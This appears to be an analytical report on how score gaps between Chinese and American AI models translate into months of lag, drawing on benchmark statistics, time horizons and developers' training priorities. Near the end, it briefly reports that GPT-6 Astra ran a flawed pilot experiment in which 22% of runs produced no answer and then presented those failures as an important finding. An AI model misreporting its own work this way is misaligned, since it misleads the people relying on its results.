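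The same problem arises at the bottom of the curve. On a very hard new test, the follower can look level with the leader because both models solve almost nothing, even though they may differ a great deal in ability.

A tie on competition mathematics is therefore weak evidence that two developers are equally good at mathematics. FrontierMath, which is much harder, still separates Chinese and American models. On its hardest problems, Kimi K3 scores 39% and the best American models score almost 90%, which is again about a 14-fold difference in the odds of solving a problem. Contest scores were too close to the maximum to show more than a small part of a gap that size.

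### Why the same gap can mean different numbers of months

To convert a difference in ability into months, one divides it by the speed at which the frontier has been advancing:

lag = difference in ability / frontier's gain per month

CAISI put V4 Pro 460 points behind GPT-5.5 and about eight months behind the frontier. The frontier must therefore have gained roughly 58 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error on SMT alone allows for any lag from zero to more than seven months.

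To estimate the lag on a test, one should divide the gap on that test by the frontier's speed on the same test. Averaging over tasks makes the curve shallower, which shrinks the gap and the speed by about the same factor, so the lag comes out roughly right. It would be a mistake to apply CAISI's speed of 58 points a month to every test, because that speed comes from a fit to individual tasks, while averaging has already shrunk the gaps. Doing so would turn the 262 points on PortBench into a lag of about four and a half months and the 70 points on SWE-bench Verified into just over one month.

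The pace of progress at the frontier has also changed. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the index and V4 Pro scored 149.2. That gap of 9.4 points equals about eight months of progress at the faster pace and 19 months at the slower one.

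Progress may have sped up again. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A gap equal to eight months of progress at the earlier pace would then equal about four months, or anywhere from under three to just over six. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

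When scores rise quickly, a small gap between models amounts to a very short lag. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) takes pairs of models in METR's assessment that were 1.6 to 1.7 index points apart and converts the gap into a three-week lag, based on a trend of 29 points a year. If scores rose half as fast, the same gap would be a six-week lag.

### Jumps and pauses at the frontier

An average speed also hides sudden changes. Suppose the leader has been gaining two points a month and the follower is four points behind, so the lag is two months. The leader then releases a model 12 points better than its last, which puts the follower 16 points behind. The backward-looking lag is still two months at first, because the leader was at the follower's level two months ago. But the forward-looking lag is now eight months, because the follower would need that long to reach the new model if it kept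 gaining two points a month.

Something like this happened in cybersecurity in spring 2026. On CTF-Archive, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored about 227 points below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, but only about 48 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6. American developers had gained most of that 227-point lead in the 11 weeks between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. This is why CAISI could match GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6, then four months old, even though GPT-5.5 was far ahead.

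A backward-looking lag can grow by at most one month each month, even if the follower stops improving altogether. Score gaps have no such limit. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew by half between late October and early December 2026, but China's backward-looking lag could have grown by at most six weeks.

When progress pauses, a tiny difference in score can add months to the lag. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and by early October the best score was only 150.3. The next advance came on 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1.

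Two Chinese models released in April 2026 scored on either side of this plateau. V4 Pro scored 149.2. The first American model to score at least that high was GPT-5, so V4 Pro's lag was about eight and a half months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 150.9, above GPT-5, so it was matched to Gemini 3 Pro instead and its lag was 4.6 months. A difference of 1.6 index points, well within the margin of error, changed the lag by almost four months.

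### Measuring ability in working time

METR measures ability in human working time, which makes the effect of pace easier to see. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the contractors' times on successful attempts. AI models then make six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with task length in place of difficulty, and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people about two hours, though AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

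Time horizons grow by doubling, so a lag in months corresponds to a ratio between two horizons. The doubling time was about seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months in November 2026, when the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

| Doubling time | Leader's horizon | Horizon of a follower seven months behind | Ratio |
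|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27 hours | 13.5 hours | 2 |
| 3.6 months | 27 hours | About 7 hours | 3.8 |

The lag is seven months in both rows, but at the faster pace the follower can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the leader's. The follower's practical disadvantage can therefore grow while the lag stays constant. A follower limited to tasks a quarter as long as the leader's would be 14 months behind at the old pace and just over seven months behind at the faster one.

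The pace also varies between kinds of task. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to the machine-learning problems of WeirdML and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. At that pace, a fourfold difference in horizon would mean a lag of almost ten months. Some of the difference from METR's 3.6 months may come from the period covered, since the WeirdML estimate ends in February 2026. The horizons also differ widely. GPT-5's was 14.5 hours on WeirdML and about two and a quarter hours on METR's tasks.

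Progress may be slower on work that is hard to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, because developers can't use them as easily for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from being graded. If so, the same difference in ability would mean a lag of more months on such work than in programming or mathematics.

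METR's measurements can hit a ceiling too. In May 2026, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks. When a model completes nearly everything it attempts, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond most of the data. How far a follower appears to trail the leader would then depend on how the fitted curve extends past the longest tasks.

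*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that all these scales have a more basic problem, because nobody knows whether one unit of measured ability is always the same amount of real ability. The logistic curve is an assumption, and other curves can fit the same scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Time horizons have the same problem. If hours of task length were the true unit of ability, the step from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

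This is a good reason not to treat a fourfold horizon as four times the ability. It matters less for backward-looking lags, because finding the date when the leader reached the follower's level only requires knowing which models are better than others. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that order, so it doesn't change the dates. The objection matters more for forecasts of when the follower will catch up, because those extend a trend line whose shape depends on the scale.

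### Why percentage gaps in the press can't be read as months

News reports often leave out both the scale and the pace. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the 6% gap for June 2026 and the 3% gap reported in October, but neither *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* nor China Daily explains the method or which scores the percentages compare.

The percentage gap between two scores depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro's score of 149.2 is 6% below GPT-5.5's 158.7. On CAISI's scale, its 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. Both gaps correspond to a lag of about eight months. Epoch AI set its scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150, and says the absolute values have no meaning. If it subtracted 100 from every score, the 6% gap would become 16%.

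Different measures also give conflicting percentages for the same period. China Daily cites Stanford's *2026 AI Index*, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March, and Bloomberg Intelligence, which put it at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. The two most likely used different scores, because otherwise China would have fallen sharply behind between March and May and then caught up again by October.

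Even a steadily shrinking gap on a single measure may not mean that the follower is catching up. If two models score 50% and 91% on a test, the second has about ten times the odds of answering a question correctly. If each developer then releases a model with ten times the odds of its old one, the scores become 91% and 99%, and the gap shrinks from 41 percentage points to eight although neither developer has gained on the other. Chinese models did improve over the summer of 2026, so saturation probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 9% to 3%, but the percentages alone can't show how much of it was catching up.

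The China Daily article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts China two to three months behind. He describes the gap as roughly one generation of models and dates its narrowing to DeepSeek's breakthrough. He doesn't derive his estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure, though readers could easily assume he does. Converting the 3% into months would require knowing when American models last scored 3% lower on the same measure.

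## Whether AI developers differ in kind of ability or only in level

Even if a follower is equally far behind the leader in every subject, its measured lag can change with a test's difficulty and the pace of progress. But the follower may also be closer to the leader in some subjects than in others. Finding out requires comparing its strengths and weaknesses with the leader's, not with people's.

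### Shared and differing unevenness

AI models are uneven by human standards. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, highly educated people from other fields scored about 22%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Experts in the subject scored 81%, and the best AI model about 95%. On VPCT, where the task is to predict which bucket a ball pictured above some ramps will fall into, three volunteers got nearly every answer right, while many models do far worse.

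This unevenness has no effect on the lag if all developers share it. Suppose every developer's models become good at science questions early and at predicting falling balls late, and the follower reaches each stage six months after the leader. Each of the follower's models then has the same scores as one of the leader's older models, and the lag is six months on every test.

Benchmarks give different lags when developers' models have different strengths and weaknesses. If the follower's model is relatively better at mathematics than the leader's, it will match one of the leader's recent models on a mathematics test but an older one on a coding test, so no single model of the leader's will match it on both.

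The clearest sign that two models differ in kind of ability is a reversal, where one beats the other by a wide margin in mathematics but loses by a wide margin in coding. A difference in level alone can't explain this, because a test that is too easy or too hard can hide the gap between two models but can't reverse their order.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows no such reversal against GPT-5.5, which tied with it or beat it on all nine of CAISI's tests. V4 Pro also scored about the same as OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini on most of those tests, so a lower level of ability could alone explain why it tied with GPT-5.5 on some tests and trailed far behind on others.

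### How far different tests agree

If models differed only in level, every test that could separate them would put them in the same order. A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks (15 according to its newsletter), with at least five models in common for each pair. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

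The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is small in practice. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two tests with a correlation of 0.79 agree on which of two models is better about 80% of the time, and two with a correlation of 0.68 agree about 75% of the time. A mathematics test therefore predicts the order of models in coding almost as well as another coding test would.

Some benchmarks fit the common order less well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its composite index and the individual benchmarks, but the lowest was 0.46, even though each benchmark contributes to the index.

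### One large component and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis compares all the benchmarks at once, whereas correlations compare them two at a time. It treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension per benchmark. The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component's size is the share of the total variation between models that lies along it. If models differed only in level and tests had no random error, a single component would capture nearly all of the variation.

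Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the scores behind Epoch AI's index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. It includes benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

The first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath's hardest tier to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model with a high value on it does well on nearly every benchmark. Epoch AI calls it general capability. In human intelligence tests, the comparable share is typically 40% to 60% (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

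Even random numbers produce components of some size, because there is always one direction in which they happen to vary most. Epoch AI therefore compared its components with those from random data of the same shape. The general component was far larger than its random counterpart. The next one was on the borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce. These are the benchmarks with the largest weights in the borderline component:

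| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall | −0.28 |
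| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high value on this component is good at agentic tasks for its general level, but weak at vision and mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic: two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI therefore nicknamed the component "Claudiness".

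The method uses no information about who made each model, so the clean split between two companies is better evidence of different profiles than the component's borderline size. A difference in level can't explain the split, because the OpenAI group includes both the powerful GPT-5 and the small GPT-4o-mini. However, filling in missing scores from similar models may have made models from the same company look more alike than they are.

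The large general component has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep version, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In the contingent version, abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference affects the lag because a follower that neglected a subject would fall behind in it only if abilities are separate. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent version, since Anthropic's models are strong at agentic coding but not exceptional at mathematics.

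The general component may also partly reflect the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a flaw in current testing, because many benchmarks measure the same thing.

### How long a profile lasts

Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The mathematics version, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's estimated difficulty but recalculates the models' ability from mathematics benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

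Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering than they did overall, and lower in mathematics. The mathematics difference was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The weakness in mathematics then became a lead. In early 2026, Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5, released in June, solved 88%, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also lists Fable 5 first on the revised FrontierMath.

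Part of the Claude profile thus disappeared within months, while the strength in software engineering remained. A follower that corrects a weakness can reduce its lag in that subject just as quickly, so a profile based on older models is a poor guide to a new one.

These indices can show only whether a model is unusually good at a subject compared with other models. They can't show whether the whole industry is advancing faster in mathematics or in software, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

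### Measuring several abilities at once

A single index cannot rank people and AI models correctly on both science questions and simple visual puzzles. A Bayesian extension of Epoch AI's index, from the summer of 2026, therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. Its test-takers include nine groups of people as well as AI models. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, one per ability, and a test-taker's expected score depends on the weighted sum of its abilities. The four axes take their names from the benchmarks that depend on them most:

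- Fluid intelligence: abstract visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: GPQA, FrontierMath and questions on hazardous biology and chemistry.
- Agentic capabilities: long tasks, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index.
- Legacy question answering: older tests, such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA, which nobody has run on frontier models.

To compare the versions, the analysts held out some scores and checked how much probability each version gave them. The total log-probability was about 1,000 higher for the version with four abilities than for the version with one, a difference of roughly 30 times the standard error. The version with four also did better than the version with three.

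Frontier models scored above every group of people in scientific knowledge and below human experts in fluid intelligence. In agentic work they just about matched skilled generalists. The leading developers share this unevenness. The extra axes probably improve the fit partly because they separate people from AI models and old models from new ones, so the better fit does not prove that Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot have different profiles.

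The data also only loosely constrain the choice of axes. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the analysts assumed an order among the groups of people and expected each model to improve on its predecessor.

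Another approach is to group benchmarks on which the same models do well. One such analysis started with 50 of Epoch AI's benchmarks and filled in missing scores with the average. This mostly grouped benchmarks by release date, because benchmarks of the same age tend to have scores for the same models. A revised version compared each pair of benchmarks using only models with scores on both, which left 27 benchmarks in four groups.

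One group of benchmarks contains tests of practical work, such as SWE-bench Verified and WebDev Arena, and, surprisingly, chess puzzles. Another contains GPQA Diamond and contest mathematics, and a third contains tests of factual accuracy. FrontierMath falls into a fourth, mixed group, so research mathematics and contest mathematics may be different abilities. But the mixed group consists largely of hard, recent tests that older models fail, so difficulty could also explain why FrontierMath is grouped separately from contest mathematics.

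A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Such a test should agree more with other tests of that ability than with tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to 56 benchmarks. It splits the models into an older and a newer group to check that weak early models aren't responsible for the results. Eight of its nine results hold in both groups, and several are stronger among newer models. It also warns that several benchmarks use the same AI model as a judge, and that the judge's habits could create correlations between their scores.

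Zhu (2026) asked in *One Capability or Many?* whether tests of economically useful work measure anything beyond general ability. The study used 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, four of them economic, and 96 configurations of AI models with scores on all 12. (The same model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations.) The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor (the equivalent of a component in this kind of analysis).

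Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement held up statistically with linear methods, but the average predicted better with tree-based methods, which were less accurate overall. A single number thus captures most of the differences between these models, and the rest seems to be more than noise.

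### Old models make tests agree more

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and overall capability across 757 models. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 in both mathematics and coding, regardless of what their developers specialize in. Different tests will therefore rank models very similarly in a sample that spans several years, even if models released in the same month have very different strengths.

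Epoch AI warns that its correlations between benchmarks depend partly on which models each benchmark covers. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Correlations based on as few as five shared models are also imprecise.

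Pooling models of very different sizes can even hide a negative correlation between benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) compares MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, which requires reasoning about short stories. Across models of very different sizes, the correlation is about +0.5, because larger models generally do better on both. Among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, it is −0.68, so models better at one tend to be worse at the other. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, likewise concludes that the dominant factor in such analyses largely reflects model size.

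Krakauer removed the effect of release date by subtracting from each score the value that the trend predicts for a model of that age. In a sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, the share of the first, general component fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive, so a model that scored above the trend on one benchmark tended to score above it on the others. This is good evidence that the general component reflects more than the passage of time.

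Zhu made the same kind of adjustment with newer data, and the main factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 75% to 60%, though the margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no fall. Zhu also points out that newer models are more capable, so the adjustment removes real progress as well as any spurious effect. It suits comparisons between models of about the same age, and Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same release period.

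Krakauer found signs that developers' models became less alike in 2024. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released over the following six months. Krakauer attributes the change to specialization. But each period contained only seven models, and the second component did not stand out from random data in either period.

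Krakauer also removed the general component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets these as trade-offs between abilities, but most of the effect is probably arithmetic. The general component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders had to add up to about zero. Five such remainders of similar size have an average correlation of −0.25 even if no ability comes at the expense of another.

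The most recent evidence comes from *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which examines closely ranked models using a November 2026 snapshot of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. It uses two models' scores on some benchmarks to predict which model will do better on another. The predictions improve with more benchmarks, so the order of close competitors isn't random from test to test. The added benchmarks may help because together they measure general ability better, or because some of them resemble the one being predicted.

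### How a small component becomes months

A component that explains very little of the variation among all models can still matter a great deal in a comparison of two recent models. Suppose a sample covers three years in which general ability rose steadily by 14 points a year, the recent pace of the frontier on Epoch AI's index, so that general ability ranges over 42 points. Suppose also that half the models are two points better at coding and two points worse at mathematics than their general ability would suggest, and the other half are the reverse.

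In this sample, the correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.95. General ability accounts for about 97% of the variation in the two subjects, and the difference in profile accounts for less than 3%. An analyst could easily dismiss that difference as noise.

Now take a leader that is better at coding and a follower that is better at mathematics, with the follower five points behind in general ability:

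| Subject | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Lag at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 160 | 155 | 5 | 4.3 months |
| Mathematics | 158 | 157 | 1 | 0.9 months |
| Coding | 162 | 153 | 9 | 7.7 months |

The follower is almost level with the leader in mathematics and nearly eight months behind in coding, assuming that the leader's older models were also better at coding. The two percentages above describe the whole sample, where a difference of a few points is small compared with three years of progress. Much less progress separates two models released a few months apart, so the same few points make up much of the gap between them.

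Whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's model leads depends on the ability tested. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a general score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. In software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra also scored 170 in mathematics, a record. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, Astra was almost two months ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general score and two and a half months behind in software engineering.

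Gaps this small could be chance, since a single score on the index is often uncertain by about three points either way. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on another test with a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they ranked it first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields but judged it bad at software engineering.

Among the Chinese models, Kimi K3 offers the best evidence of a different profile. On GDPval-AA, the test of office tasks, it was rated 174 points above GPT-5.5, enough to win about 73% of direct comparisons. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, it solved about 39% of the problems, while GPT-5.5 solved about 75%. The two models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, by wide margins, which a difference in level can't explain. Anthropic's models had much the same combination of strong agentic work and weak research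 mathematics until early 2026, so the profile is not specific to Chinese models.

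## What developers choose to train for

Kimi K3 is better than GPT-5.5 at office tasks and much worse at research mathematics. Moonshot may have decided to focus on office work, but the same results could arise without such a decision, for example if practice material for office tasks was easier to get. Test scores can't show which explanation is right, so evidence of deliberate specialization has to come mainly from developers' own statements.

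### How training makes a model uneven

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, developers teach it particular kinds of work, so this is the stage where they can specialize it most.

The main post-training method is currently reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes successful approaches more likely. A program can easily check whether a number is correct or whether code passes its tests, but not whether a chart is clear or a research idea is worth pursuing. The method therefore favours mathematics and coding in all developers' models.

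Models develop different strengths when their developers train them on different tasks. Training a model for agentic work requires an environment, such as a simulated company with files, email and accounting software, and a program that checks the model's work. Developers build these environments themselves or buy them from suppliers. A model trained in thousands of simulated offices but never on breaking into networks will probably be better at office work than at hacking.

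Customers influence training too. A company that sells mainly to programmers learns more about its model's mistakes in programming than in mathematics, and can build training environments to correct them. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The weaker model learns skills that those outputs demonstrate but may miss others.

### Catching up on one skill after another

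In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three periods, each with its own set of benchmarks. At the start of each period, a closed developer moves ahead with a new skill. Other developers then work out how it did so and close the gap.

| Period | Closed model at the start | Open-weight model that caught up | Time taken |
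|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling: short questions and simple programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | About 17 months |
| Reasoning: hard mathematics and science questions | o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic: long tasks with tools | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. That trend is based on three cases and depends on the choice of starting model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the agentic tests, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 took six months to overtake GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the starting model, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

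The periods help explain why tests disagree about the same follower. A follower may have caught up on the previous period's skill but still be far behind on the newest one. DeepSeek's V4 Pro fits this pattern well, because it was level with the leader in competition mathematics but not on PortBench. Kimi K3 fits less well, because it lagged more in mathematics, the older skill, than in most agentic work.

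Some delay is unavoidable even when a follower knows exactly what to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes, for illustration, that a new training run takes three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Three months would be more than half of the 4.8 months open-weight developers needed to match Opus 4.5.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that appears to have chosen to train for a different skill than its rivals. Cloutier and colleagues describe OpenAI and Google taking turns at the top of the reasoning tests while Anthropic made Claude programmers' default coding agent. They estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since it made its coding product, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. Their account is consistent with the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found in benchmark scores.

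This is an outside account based on products, sales and test results. It makes it very plausible that Anthropic deliberately focused on coding, but it doesn't show that the company chose to neglect mathematics. Anthropic may simply have had less success there until it released Fable 5.

### Private data and specialized work

How far a follower trails on a skill may depend on whether it can get the material to train that skill. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says that the leading American developers pay enormous sums for new environments and data, and that followers, often Chinese, buy the same material later at a steep discount. He thinks Chinese developers can currently keep up on any skill for which someone can build an environment that resembles a test in the Artificial Analysis index.

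Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle more as closed developers move into accounting, law and health care. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, but data from these fields is more often private. The tasks also require more expertise and often depend on specialized software. He concedes that very little evidence exists so far on how models compare in these fields.

Results since then are mixed. In July, Kimi K3 came first on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work. Mowshowitz reports that it led by a wide margin on the share of tasks completed without any fault, a margin he would like someone to check, but by only one point on the share of grading criteria met. In November, closed American models were well ahead on SemiAnalysis's GDPx, whose fields include law, finance and chip design. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, while no model outside OpenAI and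 Anthropic scored above 10.9%.

The GDPx result fits Lambert's argument about Chinese developers. But the 10.9% is for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and Google can afford as much private data as anyone, so spending on data can't be the whole explanation.

### What Moonshot said it wanted

Moonshot's paper *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) names "General Agentic Intelligence" as the goal. It also describes pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, which Moonshot says improved the model's abilities in both. Kimi K3's results five months later might confirm that agentic work was a priority. The model did very well in outside tests of agentic office work, including the private AA-Briefcase. It also came third on VoxelBench, a test of visual reasoning, according to Mowshowitz.

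These results support the idea that Moonshot got better at what it was trying to improve. The support is limited because "general agentic intelligence" could cover almost any work done with tools, and most developers had the same goal in 2026. The phrase would also cover AISI's simulated network attack, in which Kimi K3 got only about halfway.

Moonshot's model card describes Kimi K3 more specifically, as a "native multimodal agentic model" for long coding tasks, knowledge work and reasoning. In *Inference Dashboard / Model*, SemiAnalysis reads the card as putting agentic work and coding first, and notes that the coding examples include GPU kernels, low-level programs on which Kimi K3 matched Fable 5. But Moonshot wrote the card after it knew how well the model performed, so it may have based the description on the results.

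The same problem affects Moonshot's choice of benchmarks, most of which were agentic or vision tests. scaling01 points out that the list left out serious mathematics, cybersecurity and work with very long texts. Moonshot may not have trained for these areas, or it may have left out results it didn't like.

The list of published benchmarks is a poor guide to training priorities because it can omit an ability the developer worked on. Moonshot published no benchmark of long texts for Kimi K3, though it clearly worked on handling them. It advertises that the model can take in a million tokens at once and presents a new design that improves how information flows across long inputs.

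scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 lagged by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, which covers a broad range of subjects. On the Artificial Analysis index, more than half of which is agentic tasks and short coding problems, the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. A model that specialized in agentic work would show this difference, though the two indices also calculate their scores differently.

### Two American developers with different strengths

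OpenAI and Anthropic both have abundant computing power and don't depend on copying a stronger model. If their patterns of benchmark scores still differ, trailing developers' patterns could also differ for reasons other than distillation or a shortage of computing power.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, but on these tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. A score of 100% would mean the work was as good as Epoch AI expects from an employee, and no model reached that on any task.

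The previous round gives a rough idea of how many months 17 points represent. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 65%. So GPT-6.2 Astra did no better in November than its predecessor, and about as well as Fable 5.1, which was already available in early September. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI was at least two months behind Anthropic on these tasks, even though the two were level on the index.

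The tasks include planning research and designing graphics. In the October round, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A developer can't easily write a program that catches this kind of mistake, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does little to prevent it.

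The same two models ranked in the opposite order on GDPx, where Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, about three points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Both scores would probably be higher if the models' safety restrictions hadn't stopped them from doing some of the cyber and biology tasks. Kan and colleagues find OpenAI's newest models brilliant but unpleasant to work with. They suspect that OpenAI pushed reinforcement learning very far and gave the models poor example answers to imitate. That might explain why Astra did well on GDPx and less well on Epoch AI's tasks, but it is a guess about OpenAI's internal training.

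Some of OpenAI's results match what the company emphasizes. It highlighted mathematics in the opening paragraph of its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The company reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which is consistent with the mathematics record that Lee found.

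OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also promotes the model's ability to operate a computer, for example to fill in online forms and update customer records. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this ability, Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task. But companies open launch announcements with their best results, so this emphasis is weak evidence of what OpenAI set out to improve.

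### Limited computing power

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions after it launched Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve all its users.

A shortage of computing power would probably make a model worse at nearly everything, so it can explain why a follower is behind overall but not, by itself, an uneven profile like Kimi K3's. It does give a developer a reason to specialize, because the developer may not have enough computing power to train for every skill.

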